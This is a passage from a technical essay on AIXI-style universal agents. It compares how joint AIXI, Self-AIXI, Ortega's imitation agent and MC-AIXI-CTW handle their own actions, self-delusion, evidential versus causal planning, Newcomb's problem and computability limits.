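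Such a program needs no coordinates for W2, but it still needs code for the search and the overwriting. If that code takes 1,000 bits, Model 2 is 2^1,000 times as probable instead of 2^10,000 times. A trigger model with 100 extra bits would also still be far more probable. So free inputs may reduce the gap in probability but not eliminate it.

Wyeth's second objection is that if AIXI fully controls its actions, it would ignore the possibility that the environment is computing them, because that possibility should cancel out of the expected reward. This is true of Model 2, but the objection doesn't rule out Model 3, which also computes A's outputs from physics but adds a reward that depends on the input.

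### How unpredictable actions change the odds

Model 2 needs no extra bits for A's outputs only if its simulation can predict them. A commenter asked whether a program could save bits by using the information in the actions, which it doesn't have to encode. Christiano thought not, because all the information in A's first N outputs came from its first N inputs, which the program has to predict anyway. This argument holds if the agent's percepts determine its outputs, but not if some actions depend on chance.

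The effect of chance follows from AIXI's definition, although neither Christiano nor Wyeth calculates it. Suppose a fair coin inside the box determines which of two actions A takes at each of n steps. The laws and initial conditions don't determine how the coin lands, and a later percept shows which action A took. In the lamp example, whether A switches the lamp on depends on the coin, and the camera shows the result.

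Model 1 reads the action and gives the correct picture a probability of 1. Model 2 ignores the action, so it can do no better than give each picture a probability of 1/2. Over n tosses, its probability for the percepts falls to 2^(−n). Writing the results of the tosses into the program would avoid the wrong guesses but make it n bits longer, which has the same effect on its weight. The odds are therefore

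w(Model 1 | H) / w(Model 2 | H) = 2^(n − 10,000).

Model 3 loses one bit per toss in the same way. It starts 100 bits behind Model 2, so Model 1 catches up with Model 3 sooner.

| Random actions with visible effects | Model 1 against Model 2 | Model 1 against Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 2^10,000 | 1 : 2^9,900 |
| 5,000 | 1 : 2^5,000 | 1 : 2^4,900 |
| 9,900 | 1 : 2^100 | 1 : 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 : 1 | 2^100 : 1 |
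| 10,020 | 2^20 : 1 | 2^120 : 1 |

At one toss per second, 10,000 tosses take less than three hours. Having many trigger models doesn't prevent the reversal, because by Kraft's inequality all the programs that begin with the same physics code have a combined weight of at most 2^(−L), where L is the length of that code. After 10,020 tosses, the programs in this group that ignore the actions chosen by the tosses together have at most about a millionth of Model 1's weight.

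The remaining trigger models are longer than Model 1. For example, a program can send A's actions to W2 and add a bonus reward for one string. It predicts every toss correctly, but if the bonus takes 100 extra bits to encode, the program has only 2^(−100) of Model 1's weight. A program that uses the actions for 10,000 steps and ignores them afterwards is also longer than Model 1, because it needs code for the switch as well as the instructions for W2. Such programs can still break a tie when Model 1 predicts exactly equal rewards for two outputs. In other cases, they have almost no influence because rewards are bounded.

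Less random behaviour takes longer to have the same effect. If A follows a predictable rule 99% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin between two actions, it takes the unexpected action in 0.5% of steps. Model 2 loses an average of about 0.045 bits per step, so Model 1 catches up after about 220,000 steps. AIXI never randomizes unless two actions are tied, so the tosses would have to come from an added exploration rule, such as Thompson sampling, or from engineers who make the agent act at random for a while.

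The calculation differs from Christiano's original setup, where a short description of the universe determines everything, including A's outputs. In that universe, Model 2 determines the result of every coin flip, so the odds never change. An ordinary random-number generator doesn't help either, because it computes its whole output from a starting number. If that number has 128 bits, Model 2 can include it and lose at most about 128 bits in total.

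The coin also has to stay hidden until A acts. If A sees the result first, the toss is part of a percept, and both models need one bit to specify it. Model 2 can then compute A's action from the result without any more bits. The same happens if the coin leaves another visible trace, such as a flash of light from the box, because Model 1 has to predict that trace too. The coin also has to determine the action that A records. If noise flips the signal after A records its choice, the signal on W2 no longer matches the input that Model 1 receives, so Model 1 is the one that mispredicts.

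## Agents that predict their own actions

Christiano's critics replied that AIXI's programs receive its actions as free input and don't have to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without suspecting that the game also computes the player. But when an agent runs on a physical computer, the same laws produce its percepts and its actions. The most direct way to build this into AIXI is to use one mixture to predict both.

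### One mixture for the whole history

Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It returns to Solomonoff's original mixture and treats the history as the sequence to predict. A hypothesis ν now takes no input. It gives a probability to every history, actions included, and the joint mixture adds these up:

ξ_J(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ).

To evaluate an action a after a history H, the agent needs the probability of each percept e that could follow. It gets this by division:

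ξ_J(e | Ha) = ξ_J(Hae) / ξ_J(Ha).

It then plans by expectimax like AIXI, with these probabilities in place of AIXI's own. They are still a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, but the weights now depend on the action under consideration:

w(ν | Ha) = w(ν | H) · ν(a | H) / ξ_J(a | H).

An agent that predicts its own actions weights hypotheses partly by the probability they gave to those actions, whereas AIXI does not. If a hypothesis gave action a twice the probability that the mixture did, its weight doubles while the agent evaluates a. The agent therefore evaluates each action using different beliefs about the world, which favour the hypotheses that gave that action a higher probability than the mixture did. When the agent takes an action, the corresponding change in its beliefs becomes permanent.

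### Paying for good news

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, G1 and G2, with equal weight. G1 outputs action 1 with probability 0.9 and always gives a reward of 1. G2 outputs action 1 with probability 0.1 and always gives a reward of 0. Neither reward depends on the action.

If the agent conditions on action 1, the weight of G1 rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

| How the agent treats the action | Weight of G1 | Weight of G2 | Expected reward |
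|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on action 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Conditions on action 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Intervenes, with either action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Joint AIXI uses the first two rows, so it takes action 1. The last row is calculated by treating the action as an intervention, as AIXI does, so the weights stay the same. Action-independent hypotheses like these can determine Joint AIXI's choice, although they cannot affect AIXI's.

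The preference for action 1 is harmless here because both actions earn the same reward. Now suppose that action 1 reduces the reward by 0.3. G1 then gives a reward of 0.7 after action 1 and 1 after action 0, while G2 gives 0 after action 1 and 0.3 after action 0. Conditioning on the action gives action 1 a value of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and action 0 a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The agent therefore chooses action 1 and loses 0.3 under either hypothesis, because it treats the action as evidence for G1 even though the action does not cause G1 to be true.

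The first reward reveals which generator is running, so this mistake is brief. If the rewards came only after ten steps, the agent could take action 1 ten times and multiply the odds on G1 by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, without receiving any information about the world.

Conditioning on actions does help in Christiano's lamp example, where Model 2 simulated physics, ignored the action it received and predicted a lit lamp even if the agent left the switch off. In a joint mixture, a physics simulation outputs the action instead of receiving it. If a coin inside the box works the switch, the simulation gives half its probability to "on" followed by a lit lamp and half to "off" followed by a dark one. Conditioned on "off", it correctly predicts a dark lamp. But if the simulation is certain that the agent will switch the lamp on, conditioning on "off" reduces its weight to zero. The value of "off"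 then depends entirely on the other hypotheses that gave that action some probability, such as one in which the computer has malfunctioned.

### Self-delusion

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this kind of mistake self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's choices correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

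Now someone uses the model to choose a box without giving it the prize's location. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random. If it conditions on its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, whichever box it picked, although the true chance is still 1/2. In the records, the location of the prize influenced both the choice and the result, but it did not influence the model's choice. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, it assigns probability 1/2 to finding the prize.

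The same paper tests both methods on five slot machines. The best machine pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. The modelled expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run with conditioning, the agent chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best.

The agent got stuck because it treated its own choices as evidence about which machine was best. Choosing machine 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss then multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so each losing round doubles the odds in favor of the machine that just lost. An agent that treats its choices as interventions updates only on the payout, which leaves just the factor of 1/3. That agent tried more machines and was mostly choosing machine 1 by the end of its runs. Each method was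 run only three times, but the calculation shows that the results weren't a matter of luck.

Language models can make the same mistake when they read their own earlier output as if a well-informed person had written it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that has claimed the menu includes cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, but the chatbot keeps returning to cheeseburgers because it treats its own claim as evidence about the menu. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation is informative.

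The proposed remedy is to let the model act during training and have an expert show, after each action, what the expert would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's choice, while its own choice only affects what happens next. This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond to the model's actions. Getting the same result from recorded demonstrations alone was still an open problem, even with unlimited recordings, because the recordings don't show what the expert knew.

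### What the joint mixture learns

Wyeth and Hutter tested the joint mixture on their environment in which each percept repeats the last action. AIXI's mixture never gives these percepts a probability below a fixed positive number, whatever the actions are. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability the joint mixture gives to the copied percepts falls to zero.

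The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it. In some of these sequences, the universal mixture's probability for the copied bit keeps dropping below some fixed level under 1, however many copies came before. Such a sequence must be incomputable, because if a program could print the actions, another program could print the whole history, and the usual error bound would rule out these repeated drops.

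The joint mixture is a semimeasure, which can be normalized by dividing its probabilities for the next symbol by their sum at every step. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized version learns every deterministic environment, in the sense that its probability for the correct next percept goes to one, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The unnormalized mixture therefore also learns that the wrong bit is very unlikely compared with the right one, but it goes wrong by continuing to assign a noticeable probability to the history ending there.

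Neither theorem is about the actions joint AIXI would choose. The agent may never produce a sequence on which the mixture fails, so Wyeth and Hutter could not say whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Like AIXI, joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. The mixture therefore doesn't contain the source of the agent's histories, and the usual convergence theorems don't apply.

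In April 2025 they also left open whether normalization is enough in environments that involve chance, though they thought it unlikely. They wanted to match AIXI's result by showing fast convergence on the agent's own histories in every environment in AIXI's class. Even that result would leave the agent's predictions about actions it did not take untested, as AIXI's are.

### Evidential and causal planning

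Philosophers have long distinguished between conditioning on an action and intervening on it. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcomes one would expect given that one has taken it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to agents that act many times. In its model, a hidden state s of the world may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. An evidential agent weights each hidden state by P(s | a), and a causal agent weights it by P(s). In the earlier example, the hidden state is which generator is running.

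In one example, a parasite makes people want to pet cats, and half of the population has it. According to the agent's model, infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting has a utility of 1 and having the parasite has a utility of −10. For an evidential agent, petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so it doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent calculates −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so it pets the kitten.

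When a problem has several steps, an evidential agent can count either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose it can first pay 4 for a doctor to remove any parasite. If it doesn't, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten only a fifth of the time. An agent that counts only its next action values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, which is worse than −4, so it pays. An agent that counts its whole policy also counts as evidence that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, even though it may never meet one. This lowers its probability of infection to about 35% and raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so it doesn't pay.

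Everitt and colleagues prove that causal planning gives the same result whether an intervention sets one action or a whole policy, because an intervention never provides evidence about the hidden state. Wyeth and Hutter classify joint AIXI with the agents that treat only the next action as evidence, because its prediction of a percept doesn't depend on the actions it plans to take later.

Causal planning has a different weakness, because its answer depends on what the modeller counts as part of the hidden state. For example, a single program might toss a coin at the start and then behave as G1 or G2. If the toss is part of the hidden state, a causal agent keeps both results at 50% and values action 1 at 0.5. If the toss is ordinary chance inside the environment, there is only one hidden state, and the agent uses the program's own prediction that a reward of 1 follows action 1 with probability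 0.9. An evidential agent values action 1 at 0.9 either way. Everitt and colleagues knew of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case where the two theories disagree. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

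With a 99% accurate predictor, an evidential agent values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both boxes at $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. It would do the same at any accuracy above 50.05%. A causal agent that considers the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty values these options at $500,000 and $501,000. It takes both boxes because the second box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

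Everitt and colleagues add two sequential versions. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract under which it owes $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs, because the contract makes it take one box and the predictor can foresee that. An evidential agent doesn't sign, because it expects to take one box anyway. In the other version, the agent may look into the opaque box for free before choosing. An evidential agent declines, because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents, and so expects only $501,000 if it looks.

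| Problem | Evidential, next action | Evidential, whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Kitten with doctor | Pays doctor, doesn't pet | Skips doctor, doesn't pet | Pays doctor, pets |
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with contract | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |

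Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by whether its followers end up with more utility. By this standard, causal agents lose in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents lose in the kitten problem, so they conclude that neither theory is the final answer. Many philosophers reject the standard and think taking both boxes is rational even if it leaves you poorer. The kitten result also depends on the parasite not influencing which theory people follow. Half of each group is then infected whatever they do, so evidential agents average −5 and causal agents average −4. The evidential agent's estimate of −2 was wrong because its model described how people in general behave around kittens, not how an agent behaves after doing this calculation.

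AIXI treats its actions as interventions, which suggests that it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the problem isn't properly specified for an agent that stands outside its world, because the description doesn't determine what reward follows if someone sets the action from outside. AIXI's mixture still gives an answer, but that answer depends on which programs have the most weight.

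Let p be the weight of programs in which the opaque box is full whatever action they receive, and q the weight of those in which it is empty whatever action they receive. A third group, with weight r, reads the action first and then reports a million for one box and an empty opaque box for two. AIXI's rules allow this, because a percept may depend on any action that comes before it, and nobody has observed the contents yet. If these are the only programs, then

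value of one box = 1,000,000 × (p + r),

value of both boxes = 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (q + r).

Since the weights sum to one, the difference is 1,000,000 × r − 1,000. AIXI takes one box if r is above 0.001, even if nearly all of its weight is on programs that fix the contents in advance.

A physics simulation that computes the prediction from the state of the agent's computer belongs to p or q, because it fixes the contents of the boxes before it reads the action. AIXI therefore takes both boxes if such simulations hold more than 99.9% of the weight.

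AIXI may be unable to learn from past rounds whether the contents of the opaque box depend on its action. Suppose it has always taken both boxes and received $1,000. A program in which the opaque box is always empty and a program in which its contents follow the action both predicted this perfectly, so the odds between them are still the prior odds. If only these two programs remain and one round is left, AIXI takes one box when the second program is at most 9 bits longer than the first, and both boxes when it is 10 or more bits longer. Program lengths depend on the universal machine, so AIXI's choice in Newcomb's problem can depend on it too.

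### Separate mixtures for policies and environments

An agent can also predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about the world. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, published in 2023, define an agent called Self-AIXI that uses two mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture ξ over environments, which learns from percepts. The other, written ζ (zeta), is a mixture over policies, which learns from the agent's own actions:

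ω(π | Ha) = ω(π | H) · π(a | H) / ζ(a | H).

Here ω(π | H) is the weight of policy π, the factor that caused trouble in joint AIXI, but now it changes only the agent's beliefs about its own policy. In the example with G1 and G2, Self-AIXI would separate the habit (action 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1) from the payment (always 1 or always 0) and start with all four combinations equally likely. Taking action 1 makes the first habit more likely but leaves the two payments at 50% each. Wyeth and Hutter show that the environment part is the same as AIXI's because the two sets of weights are independent. They also note that this independence makes Self-AIXI less general than joint AIXI, because it cannot start with the idea that its habits and its surroundings have a common cause.

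Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. AIXI works out the best action at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI looks for the best next action, assuming it will then act as ζ predicts. The action it chooses is at least as good as what ζ predicted. That action becomes new data for ζ, which improves the predictions of future behaviour and leads to better choices.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the best value under ξ and Self-AIXI's value goes to zero if Self-AIXI's policy is among the policies in ζ and the agent is what they call sensible off-policy. Roughly, the second condition means that the agent's self-predictions can't be much worse after actions it avoids than after actions it takes.

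Without the second assumption, Self-AIXI can pass up a larger reward for a smaller one. Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a reward of 0.3 or pick up a key, which on the next step opens a door with a reward of 1 behind it. Suppose also that ζ contains two policies that always take the 0.3 and differ only in what they would do with the key. One, with a weight of 0.1, would open the door, and the other wouldn't. Self-AIXI then values the key at 0.1 at most, so it takes the 0.3.

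If someone handed Self-AIXI the key, it would open the door, since that is the best next action. The policy with a weight of 0.1 describes Self-AIXI exactly, but both policies correctly predict every action it takes, so their odds never change. Self-AIXI earns 0.3 per round forever, while AIXI earns 1. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI can have untested beliefs about the world, but it can also have them about itself.

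Catt and colleagues conjecture that their condition holds except in some exotic cases, and they leave the choice of policy class to later work. When both assumptions hold, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, as measured under the same prior. If that prior is dogmatic, both agents may still perform very badly.

### Choosing by sampling

Ortega returned to the subject in March 2026 with an agent that does no maximizing at all. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, starts from a universal mixture over programs that generate whole interactions, much as joint AIXI does, but treats the agent's own actions as interventions. A program's weight after a history H is

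w(ν | H) ∝ w(ν) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The probabilities that the program gave to the actions are missing from the product, so the agent learns only from what the world sends back. It uses those probabilities to choose its next action instead. It draws a program at random according to the weights and outputs an action as that program would.

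With G1 and G2, this agent first takes action 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A reward of 1 then eliminates G2, and the agent now takes action 1 with probability 0.9 because G1 does, not because it is pursuing the reward. Suppose instead that the only remaining program takes action 1 with probability 0.9 but gives a reward of 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1. Ortega's agent would still take action 1 nine times out of ten, while AIXI would always take action 0. The two-stage draw resembles Thompson sampling, but a Thompson sampler follows the best policy for the environment it drew. The two methods agree if every program's actions are optimal for the environment it describes.

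Leaving out the action probabilities prevents self-delusion between programs, but not within a single program. The program that tosses a coin between G1 and G2 is also in the mixture, and it still assigns probability 0.9 to a reward after action 1. Wyeth and Hutter briefly discuss a mixture with the same kind of update and show that it dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. This mixture in effect contains both causal and evidential predictors, and the percepts shift weight between them, but only where the percepts differ from what one of them predicted.

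The intervention rule also creates a new problem. If two programs predict the same percepts but different actions, nothing the agent does can change their odds, so it never learns which actions to imitate. Ortega's solution is to have the world demonstrate actions. At certain points in the interaction, a random draw determines whether the world or the agent writes the next action. The agent receives the world's actions as evidence. When the agent writes the action instead, its target is the action the world would have written. The agent must not be able to tell the two cases apart when it forms its prediction, and the draw must not depend on what the world was about to write.

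Under these conditions, Ortega proves a bound on how far the agent's behaviour strays from its target. Let Dₜ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target probabilities and the agent's at its t-th turn. This measures how badly the agent's probabilities predict the target, and it is zero when they match. Then

the sum over all turns of the expected Dₜ ≤ r · C.

C is the natural logarithm of one over the prior weight of the true world program. If that program has K bits and weight 2^(−K), C equals K · ln 2. The number r is an upper limit on the odds that the agent, rather than the world, writes the next action. Dominance ensures that the total error on actions written by the world is at most C, as in ordinary sequence prediction. Because a random draw decides who writes each action, the agent's turns are on average no harder to predict than the demonstrations, so the same limit applies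 to them after adjusting for how often they occur.

For a 100-bit world and even odds, the bound is 69.3. If the target is always a definite action, the agent makes at most 69.3 mistakes on average over an infinite lifetime. If the agent writes nine out of ten actions, r is 9 and the bound rises to about 624, and it grows without limit as demonstrations become rarer.

This result about behaviour is much stronger than what AIXI has for its rewards, but it measures success by how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the way the world itself would have continued. Ortega states that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety. If the world demonstrates bad actions, the agent learns them. He also shows that suitable demonstrations can teach the agent any computable way of responding to prompts, including solving planning problems for maximum reward.

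The random draw matters most where demonstrations would otherwise be selective. If the demonstrations covered only easy cases and the agent had to handle the hard ones, two programs might agree on all the data from the world and still lead to different actions in the hard cases. The agent could then predict every demonstration correctly and act badly on every turn of its own.

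## What can be computed, and what approximations keep

Ortega's agent, like AIXI, weights infinitely many programs at once, which no computer can do exactly. Critics often treat this as the decisive objection to AIXI. Defenders can reply that computers calculate π as precisely as anyone needs without writing out all its digits. But AIXI is harder to approximate than π, and Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how much harder in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

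### Degrees of incomputability

A program can calculate π to within a millionth and stop. If a quantity is only limit computable, a program can produce estimates that approach the right value, but it has no general way to tell how close they are. Lower semicomputable quantities are limit-computable quantities whose estimates never decrease. Solomonoff's probability for the next symbol is a ratio of two lower semicomputable quantities, so its estimates can rise or fall, but it is still limit computable.

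The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems that no program can solve by how hard they are. One such problem is determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A computer with a halting oracle, a device that answers this question correctly for ordinary programs, can calculate exactly the limit-computable quantities. But it can't always determine whether programs that use the oracle will stop. That takes a second, stronger oracle, and each new oracle leads to another level of the hierarchy.

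Leike and Hutter place several versions of AIXI in this hierarchy. Here, an agent is "near-optimal" if its value is always within a fixed margin ε of the best possible value.

| Machine that is powerful enough | What it can calculate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | A near-optimal agent that already knows its computable environment |
| Computer with a halting oracle | Near-optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime, or with an infinite horizon and a revised value formula |
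| Computer with a second oracle | Exact AIXI in the same two versions |
| Computer with a third oracle | Exact AIXI with an infinite horizon and Hutter's original value formula |

Exact AIXI is harder to compute than near-optimal AIXI because actions can tie. If two actions have the same value, the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other, and a program that always picks the higher estimate may never settle. Either action would be fine, but detecting the tie is difficult. Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by rounding the values to a finite grid, so the choice eventually settles on an action whose value is within a small margin of the best. That margin can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older.

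The other difficulty is that some environments may stop producing percepts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. Hutter's original infinite-horizon formula counts only the rewards in futures that never end, so an agent using it chooses the second action. The revised formula counts every reward the agent receives. It is also easier to approximate, because it doesn't require knowing whether a program will go on producing output forever. With the original formula, even near-optimal AIXI is not limit computable for some universal machines.

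Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to be of any use in practical research. Near-optimal AIXI with the revised formula meets this requirement. But the requirement is weak, because the algorithm's successive estimates may take longer than the age of the universe to become useful.

### Why no program can be AIXI

The proof that AIXI is incomputable depends on an action the agent has not taken. If a program could calculate AIXI's action after every history, another program could simulate it and act as an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else.

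AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its usual policy in this environment. The environment's program would predict every percept correctly, so its posterior weight would never fall below its prior weight. If the program is 20 bits long, the expected reward from departing from the policy would therefore always be at least about a millionth. Once AIXI expected less than that from following the policy, it would depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program calculates AIXI's actions correctly.

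For every deterministic agent that runs on a computer, there is an environment in which the agent earns 0 forever, although a single different action would have earned it the maximum reward from then on. No such environment exists for exact AIXI.

Leike and Hutter also construct a universal machine for which the value of an untried action depends on whether a certain program halts. One action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. As with the dogmatic prior, the machine gives this environment so much weight that the values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8. An agent within 1/9 of optimal must therefore choose the better action, so its choice reveals whether the program halts.

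With a larger margin, near-optimality does little to determine whether an agent takes an untried action. In the swapped version of the earlier example with programs A, B and C, action 0 was worth 0.5 and the untried action 1 was worth 5/11. These values differ by about 0.045, so an agent with a margin of 0.1 may take either action. Incomputability and reluctance to explore are separate problems. Leike gives a limit-computable agent that achieves weak asymptotic optimality, which AIXI does not.

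### AIXItl and its proofs

Hutter's first paper on AIXI included a computable version, AIXItl, which limits programs to l bits in length and t steps of running time per action. These programs are candidate policies, not environments, and each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn under the universal mixture.

AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only programs that provably never overestimate their value. Without this filter, a program could get its action chosen by overestimating. At each step, AIXItl runs the remaining programs on the history so far, stops any that exceed t steps, and takes the action with the highest estimate. By the standard of the mixture, it does at least as well as any program within the limits whose estimates it can verify.

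Each action takes time of the order of t · 2^l, in addition to the initial proof search. For l = 100 and t = 1,000, that is about 10^33 operations. A computer performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 40 million years to choose one action.

AIXItl does not close the gap between prediction and action. Its limits on length and time apply to policies, so the mixture that determines their value still contains all the environments, and the record still can't change the relative weights of environments that predict it equally well. AIXItl can also miss a better action because it relies on proofs. If an untried action is worth 0.545 but no program within the limits can prove that it is worth more than 0.49, AIXItl prefers a familiar action with a proven value of 0.5. Leike's Gödel prior exploits the same reliance on proofs.

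### Context trees and sampled futures

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW that ran on an ordinary workstation. The agent replaces AIXI's programs with context trees and its expectimax calculation with random sampling.

It first writes all actions and percepts as bits. A context tree predicts the next bit of a percept by following the most recent bits of the history, from the latest backwards, until it reaches a leaf. For example, the leaf for histories ending in 10 might give the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. Each leaf keeps its own count of zeros and ones, and its estimate is

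(number of ones + ½) / (number of bits + 1).

The estimated probability of a one is 1/2 before any data arrive and 0.95 after nine ones and no zeros. The agent combines all trees up to a fixed depth, such as 96 bits, and weights each tree by 2^(−n), where n is the length in bits of the code for its shape. There are far too many trees to list, but they share branches, so the Context Tree Weighting algorithm can calculate the mixture exactly in time proportional to the depth. As in AIXI, the trees use actions as context and never predict them.

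To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures. In each simulation, it picks an action, draws a percept from the mixture, updates the trees as if that percept had occurred, and repeats these steps until it reaches the horizon. In the part of the future it has already explored, it favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely simulated. Beyond that, it picks actions at random. After a set number of simulations, it takes the action with the highest average total reward. With unlimited simulations, these averages would converge to the expectimax values.

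Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems without giving it the rules. The table shows its average reward per step on eight of them, after enough training to perform at or near the optimum.

| Problem | Training steps | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze without useful observations | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger: listen, then choose one of two doors | 25,000 | 1.12 |
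| Extended Tiger: also stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid without useful observations | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, a three-card game | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

The rewards use different scales, so the rows can't be compared. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against that opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learning algorithms on all eight problems. Planning several steps ahead mattered most in Extended Tiger, where a simpler planner with the same trees averaged −0.97. The ninth problem, a version of Pacman with 10^60 possible states, was far larger, and the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts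 after eating a power pill.

The experimenters made the agent explore, so these scores don't show that it knows when to explore. During training, it took a random action with a probability that started between 90% and 99.99%, depending on the problem, and then fell. In tic-tac-toe, the formula for this declining probability still gives 61% after 500,000 steps. The tests ran without random actions. Veness and colleagues explain that full Bayesian planning would need a horizon too long to compute, so they used horizons of 2 to 12 steps and added exploration separately.

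A short horizon makes an agent less willing to experiment. In the earlier example with a one-step penalty, trying action 1 was worthwhile only if the number of remaining steps exceeded 2^(K(B) − K(C)). With a horizon of 12, an agent tries it only if B is at most 3 bits longer than C. If the horizon always stays 12 steps ahead, waiting doesn't make the agent more willing to try it.

### What the trees predict for an untried action

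Limiting the depth of the trees removes some of the hypotheses that caused problems for AIXI. In the cheese maze, each step takes 11 bits, so a tree that reads 96 bits includes the last nine actions. It can't represent a bonus for one particular sequence of ten actions unless the percepts within those 96 bits contain some trace of the earlier actions. In Pacman, where each step takes 26 bits, the same tree includes only the last four actions. The depth limit therefore excludes Christiano's Model 3, which has a long trigger string, but it also excludes the physics simulation on which Model 3 was based.

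The trees still have to predict something for untried actions, and the smallest case shows how. Suppose there are two actions, each percept is a single reward bit, and the trees have a maximum depth of one. Then there are only two trees. The shared tree ignores the action and keeps one count, while the separate tree keeps a count for each action. Both have a one-bit code, so each has a weight of 1/2.

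Suppose the agent has taken action 0 on all of its first 99 steps. The two trees have made identical predictions, so their weights are still equal, but they make different predictions for action 1.

| Reward on all 99 steps | Prediction for action 0 | Shared tree, action 1 | Separate tree, action 1 | Mixture, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.7475 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.2525 |

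With one step left, the agent stays with action 0 if its rewards have been high and tries action 1 if they have been low. This is reasonable, but it comes from the initial estimate of 1/2 and the equal weights, not from evidence about action 1. After a million more steps of action 0, the separate tree would still predict 0.5 for action 1.

How engineers encode rewards can matter as much as the choice of universal machine does for AIXI. Rewards in Tiger range from −100 to 10, and the agent stores them as 7-bit numbers after adding a constant to make them non-negative. If the constant is 100, a leaf without data gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1, so the stored number averages 63.5, a reward of −36.5. Adding an eighth bit, which no actual reward uses, raises the average to 127.5, a reward of 27.5. Trees that separate an untried action from the others would then give that action a higher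 expected reward than the pot of gold, which is worth 10.

Veness and colleagues argue that if the agent can recover from every mistake and its trees are deep enough to describe the environment, its long-run average reward approaches the best possible. They admit that the argument isn't completely rigorous. They also expect the agent to do badly where no tree of moderate size predicts well, as with real images or sound.

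### Neth's dilemma

Incomputability also weakens the defence that Solomonoff priors based on different machines come to agree as data accumulate. Sven Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations don't always come to agree. Defenders therefore lose the guarantee of agreement if they use an approximation, and nobody can use the exact prior.

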